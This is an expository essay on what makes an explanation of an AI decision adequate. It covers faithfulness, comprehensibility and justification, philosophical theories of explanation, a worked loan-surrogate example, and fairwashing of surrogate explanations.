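# What makes an explanation of an AI decision adequate: accuracy, understandability and justification

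## What is an explanation of a machine's decision?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a computer system produced its output, in a form that a person can use. Lenders, hospitals, welfare offices and police forces rely on such systems to help judge who will repay a loan, which patient to treat first, who should receive a benefit or where to send patrols. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, point out that most of these systems only recommend and a person then decides. This does not make the consequences any smaller for the people concerned.

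Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that builds and tests such explanations. The name came into wide use after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals on systems that people could understand and trust. The field has not settled what an explanation is. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) compares the definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" in a dozen earlier works. Some define an explanation as an assignment of causal responsibility, others as a simpler approximation of a complex model, and methods based on such different definitions solve different problems. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) still reports no convergence on the meaning of "explanation" or the related term "justification".

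### Models, features and black boxes

A model here is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. The description consists of input features, each a single recorded fact, such as an applicant's monthly income, number of missed payments or postcode. The output may be a score, a class, a decision or a text. A typical credit-scoring system returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and the lender refuses anyone whose number is above a chosen threshold.

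In older programs people wrote the function by hand, but in machine learning another program, the learner, produces it. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) describe this step formally in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. The learner takes in *n* past cases, each with its features and known result, and returns a function *b*, which gives the output *b*(*x*) for a new case with features *x*. The developers then run *b* on further cases whose results they know. The model's predictive accuracy is the share of these cases in which the output matches the known result.

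A black box is a system whose computation from input to output is hidden from its users or too complex for them to follow. Rudin (2018) distinguishes these two causes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Some models are trade secrets, such as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 factors as input, and outsiders cannot see how it combines them. Other models are too complex for people to understand even if they can read every line.

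Neural networks are the main example of a model that people can inspect in full and still not understand. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) explains why by comparing them with expert systems, the first commercially viable AI. Expert systems worked with symbols that stood for things in the world, so a user could follow their reasoning. A neural network has many millions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Nobody chose any of these numbers for a reason, and a complete printout of them would be of no use to a loan applicant.

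A model can predict accurately and still rely on the wrong features. Guidotti and colleagues cite a classifier for telling wolves from huskies that labelled an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the background. Such a model does well on photographs like those in its training data but mislabels huskies photographed in snow, and no one could predict that error from its earlier accuracy scores.

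### The 2018 definition

Guidotti and colleagues also gave an influential definition of an explanation. They call it an "interface" between people and a decision maker that must be "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans". The decision maker here is the model, even if a person communicates the decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a review of about 400 contributions, adopted the definition almost word for word.

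An explanation is a proxy for a decision process that people cannot follow, so it should leave them with the beliefs they would have formed if they could. Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. An explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong about the world. A faithful explanation of the wolf classifier mentions the snow, and although snow is a poor basis for the label, that is a flaw in the model rather than the explanation. Most measures of faithfulness involve changing the input or the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

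The second condition, comprehensibility, depends on the time and training of the person receiving the explanation. Guidotti and colleagues note that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while someone handling a loan file may prefer a fuller one. In Tajouri and colleagues' loan examples, the applicant learns that another 100 euros of monthly income would have secured the loan, while the developer gets each feature's contribution in log-odds, the scale on which that type of model adds contributions together. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, compare this to a doctor who gives a patient the main findings behind a diagnosis and takes a colleague through the technical steps from symptoms and tests. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainability.

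Little evidence on this second condition existed when the definition appeared. Some of the studies that Guidotti and colleagues surveyed used the size of an explanation, such as the number of rules or the depth of a decision tree, as a rough measure of how hard it is to understand. None included a real experiment on how long people needed to understand an explanation.

### The demand for justification

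An applicant may understand how the model arrived at a refusal and still want to know whether the refusal was right. The applicant is then asking for a justification, which gives grounds for thinking that an output is right or reasonable, whatever process produced it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, also distinguishes justification from explanation. He defines a justification as showing why a decision is good, and it need not describe how the system made it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018)Links an explanation to the question "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification to the question "why should we believe the prediction is correct?"

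"Right" means true when applied to a prediction and acceptable when applied to a decision. The grounds for a prediction are evidence, such as the fact that past borrowers with several missed payments often defaulted, while the grounds for a decision include law, policy and fairness. Tajouri and colleagues are concerned with acceptability. In one of their examples, a lender tells an applicant that the applicant's income is below the level needed to cover the monthly instalments. This describes the process, but the applicant can fairly ask who set the level and why. The justification in the example adds the lender's policy of not exposing borrowers to risks they cannot bear, and the statistics and regulatory guidelines behind the level.

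An explanation can be true without justifying the decision. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The only grounds anyone can give for such an agent's action are that it maximised the reward, which is correct but gives nobody a reason to accept the action.

The grounds for a decision usually have to come from outside the model. Training produces parameters, none of which records why missed payments should matter to a lender or why a postcode should not. Such reasons can be kept in a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules about a domain that is separate from the program that uses them. The idea has a history in expert systems. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that the builders of these systems found it inadequate merely to put a program's rules into words and began to add arguments for the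 decision.

Doran and colleagues proposed connecting a knowledge base to a learned model. The model returns symbols with its output, such as the names of objects it detected in a photograph. A reasoning engine looks up how those objects are related in the knowledge base and deduces how they bear on the output. If the output is "factory" and the symbols name a conveyor belt and a row of machines, the knowledge base supplies the fact that such things are common in factories. The deduction makes the label reasonable, but it does not establish that the model relied on the conveyor belt. The model may have relied on something other than the objects it named, as the wolf classifier did.

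There is some evidence that people benefit from grounds of this type. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown used domain knowledge to justify predictions to users with no expertise in machine learning. In their experiment, these users became significantly better at telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

### One decision or the whole model

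A local explanation concerns a single output, and a global explanation concerns the behaviour of the model across all inputs. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate both with a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. Their applicant has a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. The calculation starts from the model's average output, 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3, and the stable job takes away 0.1:

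0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

The result is above the threshold, so the lender refuses the application, and the defaults contributed most to the result. A global explanation repeats this calculation for every applicant and averages the size of each feature's contribution, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the illustration, the averages are 0.55 for recent defaults, 0.35 for income and 0.22 for the job. Such a ranking is useful to an auditor but can mislead an individual applicant, because a feature with a small average may have decided that applicant's case.

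The other main distinction is between a model simple enough to read and an explanation that someone constructs afterwards. Guidotti and colleagues list three types of model that researchers generally accept as readable: decision trees, sets of if-then rules, and linear formulas. A lender could use this one, again from Tajouri and colleagues, in which a higher score makes refusal more likely:

score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history

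Whoever reads the formula is reading the decision process, and no proxy comes into it.

The common substitute for explaining a black box directly is a surrogate, a simple model built to imitate it. A global surrogate imitates the black box on all inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only on cases similar to the one being explained. LIME, a well-known local method, makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a small linear formula to the outputs.

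The usual score for a surrogate is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. It is calculated like predictive accuracy, with the model's outputs in place of the true results. Fidelity compares only outputs, and Rudin objects that this is not enough to call a surrogate an explanation, since one that performs almost identically to the black box "might use completely different features".

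Counterfactuals offer a way to check an explanation. A counterfactual states what the output would have been if the input had differed in a specified way. For example, this applicant would have got the loan with a monthly income of 1,200 euros and no defaults in the past year. Applicants like such statements because they indicate what to change. Counterfactuals are also relevant to causation because, on the classical account that Miller summarises, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first.

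### A lender, a postcode and 100 applicants

Suppose a lender's model, a neural network, refuses everyone who lives in one postcode and approves everyone else, and nobody at the lender knows this. Of 100 applicants, 30 live in the postcode, and 28 of those have three or more missed payments on their record, as do three of the other 70. An analyst searches for a simple rule that reproduces the model's outputs and arrives at a surrogate that refuses applicants with three or more missed payments and approves everyone else.

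| Applicants | Number | Model | Surrogate | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the postcode, three or more missed payments | 28 | refuses | refuses | 28 |
| In the postcode, fewer than three | 2 | refuses | approves | 0 |
| Elsewhere, three or more missed payments | 3 | approves | refuses | 0 |
| Elsewhere, fewer than three | 67 | approves | approves | 67 |
| All | 100 | | | 95 |

The surrogate has 95 per cent fidelity, but for all 28 people in the first row it is wrong about what would have changed the decision, which is what a refused applicant would ask. If we set their missed payments to zero and change nothing else, the surrogate predicts approval for all 28, but the model still refuses them because of their postcode. If we restore the missed payments and change the postcode instead, the model approves all 28 and the surrogate predicts refusal.

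The surrogate scored highly because, in these records, a rule about missed payments picks out nearly the same people as a rule about addresses. Of the 31 people with three or more missed payments, 28 live in the postcode. The two rules give different results for only five applicants, and these are the five on whom the model and the surrogate disagree. An analyst satisfied with 95 per cent agreement will probably dismiss those disagreements as noise.

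The explanation "refused for three missed payments" is easy to understand. Missed payments are also an accepted ground for refusing a loan, and the 28 people did miss them, so a careful loan officer might have refused them all. The explanation's only fault is that it misdescribes what the model did. An applicant who believes it, clears the debts and reapplies with a clean record will be refused again. The two people in the postcode with fewer missed payments are even worse off, because the surrogate predicts that they would have been approved and so provides no reason for their refusal.

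An explanation can also be accurate and still fail one of the other demands. "Refused because of your postcode" is faithful to the model and easy to understand, but it gives the applicant no good reason to accept the refusal. If the lender replaced the model with a network that did weigh missed payments, a full list of the network's parameters would represent the decision process without error, and the lender might have excellent grounds for the outputs, but the applicant would not understand the list.

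Real software has excluded people by neighbourhood. Guidotti and colleagues mention the program Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. It unintentionally left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood got the service. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a deliberate version, in which an employer's filter rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent district and the employer claims to be supporting the local economy. That employer uses an acceptable reason to hide the true one. The analyst in the loan example did not try to hide the true reason, but the loan applicant is just as badly informed.

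A surrogate can also make the opposite error by including an unacceptable ground that the model never used. Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS. ProPublica, a US news organisation, fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems not to be linear, and Rudin considers it entirely possible that its scores do not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. ProPublica also reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Rudin's objection does not apply to this second finding, because it compares COMPAS's outputs with what later happened and needs no surrogate.

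## What do philosophers require of an explanation?

The surrogate in the loan example matched the model on 95 of 100 applicants, but the reason it produced was wrong for 28 of the 30 refusals. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation needs beyond correct prediction. Their accounts draw mostly on cases from physics, medicine and everyday accidents, but each also implies something about what an explanation of a model's output should contain. The lender's model, which refuses everyone in one postcode and approves everyone else, is a useful test of these accounts.

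### Deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the event and whose premises state general laws and the particular conditions at the time. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the deduction must need at least one general law. The premises must be true and testable by observation or experiment. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside the tube. It then rises because, once the heat reaches it, it expands by more than the glass did. The laws of expansion and the facts about this thermometer together imply the drop and the rise. Explanation and prediction have the same form on this account, so anyone who had known those laws and facts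 beforehand could have predicted what the mercury would do.

In the lender's case, the law is that the model refuses everyone in the postcode, and the condition is that this applicant lives there. Together these imply the refusal. The surrogate's rule that the model refuses everyone with three or more missed payments is false, because the model approves three such people who live outside the postcode. Hempel also distinguished laws from regularities that merely happen to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives his example that even if every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, being on the board does not explain why any of them is bald. A pattern in 100 loan records may also merely happen to hold, in which case the next 100 applicants might not follow it.

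The best-known counterexample concerns a flagpole. When the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s*:

*s* = *h* / tan θ

Anyone who knows the pole's height and the angle can deduce the length of the shadow, and the deduction explains why the shadow is that long. The formula also works in reverse, *h* = *s* × tan θ. This deduction uses the same laws and meets the same conditions, but hardly anyone thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. The lender's model allows a similar reversal. It refuses everyone in the postcode and no one else, so a refusal implies that the applicant lives there but does not explain why.

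The philosopher Wesley Salmon added an example in which the supposed explanation is irrelevant. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills don't explain why he does not become pregnant. An analyst could make the same mistake by telling the 28 applicants that the model refuses everyone who lives in the postcode and has three or more missed payments. This rule has no exceptions and implies all 28 refusals, but applicants who acted on it would clear debts that had made no difference to the decision.

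### Causes

The obvious diagnosis is that an explanation should cite causes, and a shadow does not cause a flagpole. It is harder to say what makes one thing a cause of another. Salmon first tried to do it with probabilities. Roughly, a factor belongs in an explanation only if it changes the probability of the outcome when one holds the other relevant factors fixed. In the lender's records, with the bar meaning "given":

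| Probability | Value |
|---|---|
| P(refusal) | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| P(refusal \| three or more missed payments) | 28/31 ≈ 0.90 |
| P(refusal \| postcode) | 30/30 = 1 |
| P(refusal \| postcode, three or more missed payments) | 28/28 = 1 |

Among people in the postcode, missed payments make no difference, so Salmon's test discards them, even though they look highly relevant across all applicants. The test can do this only because five applicants have one feature without the other. Otherwise, the two features would apply to exactly the same people, and no calculation could separate them. More generally, probabilities do not settle causal structure. The pattern of dependence can be the same whether B causes both A and C, or A causes B and B causes C.

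Salmon's version dropped the requirement that an explanation make its outcome certain or even likely. The same facts about treatment and infection can explain why one patient recovered quickly and why another, with the same probability of recovery, did not. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon considered it untenable to accept only deductive explanations when physics suggests that the world is not deterministic. The point also applies to language models, which usually choose each word by a weighted random draw.

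He later turned to physical processes, and required an explanation to trace the processes and interactions that led to an event. For a model, this would mean a record of the computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with this account, which Christopher Hitchcock illustrated with billiard balls. A struck ball carries both its momentum and a smudge of chalk from the cue into the next collision, and the account gives no way to identify the momentum as the relevant factor. A complete log of a neural network's arithmetic has the same problem on a much larger scale. The encyclopedia also discusses a gas that expands into a larger container. Even if someone could trace all 6 × 10²³ molecules, the record would omit the fact that countless other paths would have led to the same pressure. Likewise, a log of one refusal does not show that the model would have refused the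 applicant whatever their income.

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, requires less of an explanation. To explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is always too large for anyone to describe in full. A car crash depends on the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also on the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. The information can be abstract, or even negative, as when someone explains that a CIA man's presence at a death was a coincidence. The causal history of the lender's refusal goes back beyond the application form to the training data and the developers' choice of features, and an applicant might reasonably want to hear about those.

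Lewis also listed ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory. It may be false, too thin or stale, address the wrong part of the history, come in a form the recipient cannot absorb, or leave an existing mistake uncorrected. It may also be correct without the explainer having had good reason to believe it. Lewis gave no credit for telling people what they hope to hear, not even as a merit to weigh against falsehood. This is a strict standard for explanations that people rate highly because they sound convincing.

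### Interventions

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to what would change if someone intervened. An intervention, roughly, changes one factor and nothing else except what that factor affects. A factor helps to explain an outcome if some intervention on it would change the outcome. On this account, a flagpole's height helps to explain the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length does not help to explain the pole's height. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, whereas shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip leaves the pole unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting information as useful for manipulation and control, and a refused applicant wants this kind of information too.

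This account suits models unusually well, because anyone with access can change one entry in an application and run it again. Such an experiment traces the 28 refusals to the postcode without relying on the records happening to contain unusual cases. However, a real change in someone's life may alter several entries at once. Someone who moves house may also end up with a new job and a higher rent, and if a model used those features as well, an experiment on the postcode alone would not predict the next decision.

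### Questions and contrasts

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, rejected the assumption that explanation is a relation between a theory and a fact. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express several questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may ask why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it and did not hand it back. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second of these. Three things therefore fix a why-question:

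- the topic, which is the fact in question
- the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind
- the relevance relation, which is the kind of factor that counts as an answer.

Whether a why-question has an answer can depend on the comparison it makes. Suppose a mayor has paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If his mother asks why he has it and her other sons do not, his syphilis is a good answer. But if everyone at his country club also has untreated syphilis, it does not explain why he has paresis and the other members do not. Similarly, a refused applicant's postcode can explain why the model refused them and not their cousin across town. If the model also refused their neighbour and they ask why it refused only them, an honest explainer would correct the question.

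Which cause people cite as the explanation also depends on their interests. Van Fraassen borrows an example in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake block and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Each takes as given some factor that another imagines changing. The planner, for example, takes the brakes as given and asks what difference a clear view would have made.

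To show that even the flagpole case depends on context, van Fraassen told a story about a tower and its shadow. The owner says he built the tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. A maid says he chose the height so that the shadow would cover the spot where he first declared his love to a woman he later killed. If the maid is right, the shadow seems to explain the height. Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that the owner's desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. This seems right, since he wanted the shadow before he built the tower that cast it.

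They also objected more generally that if context may supply any relevance relation, a believer in astrology can explain the hour of a death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen replies that context selects only among factors that science already counts as relevant. Similarly, the audience's interests would determine which of the factors that affected an AI's output an explanation includes, but could not add others. If missed payments did not affect a loan decision, the explanation would exclude them, however much the applicant or the lender wanted to discuss them.

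Philosophers disagree about whether contrast is part of explanation itself. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" can and should be read as equivalent. Lewis treated a contrast as a way of asking for one part of the causal history. Asked why he went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford or Uppsala, he could answer that Monash University invited him. His fondness for trains and good philosophers was also a cause, but it would have been a cause of the other trips too. On either view, the explainer has to find out which alternative the questioner has in mind, so the disagreement makes little practical difference to the design of AI explanations.

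### Does understanding require truth?

Hempel and Oppenheim required the premises of an explanation to be true, rejecting the weaker requirement that they be well supported by evidence. Under the weaker requirement, an account could be a correct explanation one year and stop being one the next, when new evidence came in, whereas people would ordinarily say that it had never been correct. Philosophers who write about understanding are often more lenient. Oh and Jin (2026) review this work in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Catherine Elgin holds that a representation can be "true enough", depending on the body of argument and theory it belongs to. Emily Sullivan argues that a deliberate simplification, or idealisation, does not lose its value just because it is false.

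Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify what a person is supposed to understand. Oh and Jin distinguish understanding why something happened from objectual understanding, or grasping how the items in some domain are connected, even if only probabilistically. A loan officer who has learned the missed-payments rule has a little objectual understanding and can forecast most of the model's outputs. But the officer does not understand why the model refused any of the 28 people, and the advice that follows from the rule is useless to those applicants. A false explanation is tolerable only if its falsehood does not affect the conclusions its recipient will draw from it, and this has to be checked for each use.

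### Approximate models and everyday explanations

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter apply a similar thought to explainable AI in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They observe that most methods in the field build a simple model that approximates a complex one, as scientists do with nature. Newtonian physics, for example, is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know roughly where it fails. A refused applicant who is given a simple model of the decision system does not know where that model fails. The three write that these methods, at best, yield explanations that are "locally reliable but globally misleading".

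An example from Miller illustrates the difficulty with linear explanations, which give each feature a single weight. Someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If it turns out to have three wings, it is probably a bee that lost one. If it has two, it may well be a fly. It is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. Losing one wing changes nothing, losing two changes the answer, and the effect of the wings also depends on the legs, so any single weight for "wings" will be wrong for some changes. The weight also depends on what the method compares the input with, which the recipient never sees. If the method greys out parts of a photograph to test their importance, parts that were already grey appear to have no effect. If it blurs them instead, colour appears to have no effect.

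Their alternative is a contrastive explanation in the form of a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues had already stated the search for one as a mathematical problem:

arg min over *c* of max over λ of: λ(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*)

Here *x* is the applicant's actual data, *c* is an altered version, *f*(*c*) is the model's output for it, *T* is the output the applicant wanted, and *d* measures how far *c* is from *x*. The first term penalises any version that misses the wanted output, λ sets how heavily, and the second term keeps the changes small. The search queries the black box itself, so its answer is exact for the case it describes. For the lender's 28 applicants, it could not return a version that changes only missed payments, because no such change alters the output. However, the search returns only one of many possible alternatives, and Mittelstadt and his co-authors concede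 that this helps only if the applicant cares about that alternative.

Much of the case rests on Miller's review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concluded that people want explanations that are contrastive, selected and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, usually because the outcome surprised them. They expect one or two causes, not the whole history. And they get explanations in conversation, where the explainer adapts to what the listener already believes.

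These findings describe what people ask for and accept, and a dishonest explainer can exploit each one. For example, whoever selects the cause can choose one that sounds respectable. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn of this, and suggest that people should be able to argue with an explanation and contest the decision behind it. An accurate explanation can be selective and conversational, but these qualities do not make an explanation accurate.

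### Explanation for a purpose

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Andrés Páez makes understanding the goal of explainable AI as a whole. He argues that until researchers know what it means to understand a model or a decision, their methods lack a well-defined aim. He would also relax the demand that explanations be true, which he thinks is impossible to meet for many machine learning models, and judge a method by how well it suits the people who use it.

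Nyrup and Robinson (2022) developed a related position for medicine in *Explanatory Pragmatism*. They hold that how explainable a system is depends on the audience, the context and the purpose. They make this explicit partly because arguments about whether a system is explainable often conceal a disagreement about what the explanation is for. Their case study is a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. A doctor deciding on treatment and an engineer looking for errors need different things from it, and no single explainability score would cover both.

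The risk in pragmatism is that people's purposes can conflict. A lender may want the applicant to leave satisfied, and "three missed payments" would achieve that even if it were inaccurate. Nyrup and Robinson's framework helps identify this conflict, but ruling out the lender's answer takes either the applicant's purpose, which is to get a loan next time, or a requirement of accuracy that applies to every purpose. Van Fraassen's restriction to factors that are really relevant is a requirement of the second kind, and pragmatists can adopt it without giving up anything else.

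Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) take nearly the opposite view in *What Is Interpretability?* They argue that familiar philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else, and that complexity makes a network harder to understand but no less explainable. A network's parameters and an applicant's data together imply the output, much as the laws of expansion and the facts about a thermometer imply the rise of the mercury. They describe interpretation as a further step, in which someone turns an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

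The argument that a network's full set of parameters explains its decisions is persuasive up to a point. Unlike a log of a single computation, the parameters determine what the network would do with any input. Lewis likewise allowed a theory to explain by implying the relevant information, whether or not anyone draws the inference. But the 2018 definition requires an explanation that people can comprehend, so by that definition someone must still derive one from the parameters. The two sides can agree on all the facts about a network and differ over whether to call a printout of its parameters an explanation. Their main disagreement is over how much accuracy a more understandable version may give up.

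### Explaining the model and explaining the world

So far the thing to explain has been an output of the model. Scientists often want something else. They train a model on brain scans or chest X-rays, apply an explanation method to it, and hope to learn about the brain or the disease. Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not add up to an explanation of the phenomenon, even if both are perfect. Their argument runs as follows:

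1. A test of reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world.
2. A test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model.
3. Neither test examines how the world produces its outcomes, which is what a claim about causes or mechanisms describes.
4. Two models can make identical predictions by different internal means, one that mirrors the phenomenon and one that does not. Both can pass both tests.
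5. Passing the tests therefore cannot show that the explanation describes the phenomenon.

They support it with three cases. In a study by DeGrave and colleagues, networks learned to detect covid-19 from chest X-rays, and faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance in new hospitals.

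In the second case, a feature is linked to the disease everywhere, as the positioning of the patient might be. A model that uses positioning and one that uses pathology would then give the same result for every patient anyone could test, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. Someone would have to create a case where the results differ, for example by finding a ward that positions all its patients alike, and this would require some knowledge of the disease or the ward. In the third case, a model matches the phenomenon on every possible input but works differently inside. A scientist whose model happened to work the same way as the phenomenon would hold a true belief only by luck, which is one of the faults on Lewis's list.

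The natural reply is to allow only models that respect known causes. Oh and Jin object that the explanation then returns an assumption the scientist put in at the start. They are correct, but the objection is less damaging than it sounds, because most science combines earlier causal knowledge with new data, and a model with the right overall structure could still show which of its permitted causes matters most.

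Oh and Jin's appeal to luck supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They argue that evidence cannot justify a true belief if the same evidence would be present were the belief false. Applied generally, this principle would rule out almost all fallible evidence, including a good thermometer's reading, which looks the same on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Reliability and faithfulness could still make a structural claim more probable if accurate models usually shared the structure of what they predict. Oh and Jin, following Sullivan, think that they usually do not. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the evidence has to come from outside the two tests, so a weaker form of Oh and Jin's main conclusion still holds.

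Woodward's account puts a different limit on the third case. Suppose the inputs are causes of the outcome, such as the doses of several drugs, and the model correctly predicts what would happen under every intervention, meaning every dose that anyone could administer. A faithful explanation would then show which drugs make a difference. This is a causal explanation of recovery, although not of the mechanism in the body. Oh and Jin count counterfactual organisation as part of a phenomenon's structure, and a perfect model would be informative about that part. But ordinary validation does not show that a model is this accurate, because it checks only the doses that patients received, and doctors tend to give larger doses to sicker patients.

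When a model diagnoses lung disease from an X-ray, it infers the disease from a shadow on the lung that the disease caused, much as one can infer a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow. However accurate this inference is, it does not explain why the patient is ill.

Oh and Jin allow a more modest use, in which the explanation suggests a hypothesis that theory or experiment must then support. Their argument also does not apply to the refused loan applicant's question, "why did the lender refuse me?", because that question is about the model and a faithful explanation can answer it. Whether missed payments lead to default is a question about borrowers, but people can easily mistake an attribution that gives missed payments a large weight for an answer to it.

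## What makes an explanation accurate to the model?

Before a refused applicant can rely on an explanation of the model, someone has to establish that it is faithful. The most common test is the fidelity of a surrogate *c* to the black box *b*. For a set *X* of cases:

fidelity(*c*) = (1/|*X*|) × Σ 1[*c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)]

The sum runs over every case *x* in *X*, and the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ.

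### Same outputs, different process

High fidelity on one set of cases is weak evidence of high fidelity on others. The missed-payments surrogate, for example, failed on altered versions of the real applicants. Even a surrogate that matches the model on every possible input may compute its outputs differently.

Two programs can each sound an alarm when exactly one of two sensors is on. The first checks that at least one sensor is on and that they are not both on. The second checks whether the left sensor is on without the right, or the right without the left. The programs agree on all four possible inputs, so each has 100 per cent fidelity to the other. But only the first has a step that detects both sensors being on, so an engineer debugging the second program from a description of the first would look for a fault in a step that does not exist.

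Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, state the assumption behind fidelity, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The alarm example shows that different processes can produce the same predictions, so a match between the surrogate and the model does not prove that their processes are the same. A mismatch does prove that their processes differ, because the same process always gives the same outputs.

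### Fairwashing

A dishonest company can exploit this gap. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program called LaundryML that searches for surrogates that imitate an unfair model but look fairer than it is. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in the share of people who receive a given output. LaundryML looks for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

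(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ*K*

Here the error is the share of cases where the rules and the black box disagree, *K* is the number of rules, and β and λ are the weights on unfairness and length.

They tried this on two datasets. One holds 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other holds 6,167 offenders from Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They used part of each dataset to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Another part stood for a group of people who sue over the model's decisions and demand an explanation. LaundryML produced 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings. From those with at most half the black box's unfairness, the researchers took the one with the highest fidelity:

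| Dataset | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence placed gender second for the income model and last for its surrogate. In the reoffending data, race fell from fifth for the model to thirteenth for the surrogate.

Misleadingly fair explanations were even easier to produce for single decisions. The researchers searched for a separate rule list for each of 2,634 women and 285 black defendants who had received the unfavourable output. At the highest setting of β, they always found a list that gave the same output as the black box for that person. For the women, these lists showed no unfairness among similar people.

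The income result is the more worrying of the two in the table, because the reoffending surrogate disagrees with the model on a quarter of cases, which should make an auditor suspicious. An auditor who has the black box's outputs can also calculate this type of unfairness directly, without a surrogate. Fairwashing is therefore mainly a danger to people who see only the explanation, as most applicants do. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such surrogates also work for people outside the group they were built for and transfer to other black boxes. They suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among all the surrogates with high fidelity, because a fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence of a fair model if the variation is wide.

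### Faithfulness and plausibility

A fairwashed rule list is convincing, but a convincing explanation isn't necessarily accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it is convincing and faithful if it is accurate to the model, and they complain that many researchers measure one quality while claiming the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

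Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should test an explanation's faithfulness to the model by asking people whether it looks right. People who need the explanation don't know how the model works, so they can only compare it with how they would have decided themselves. Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

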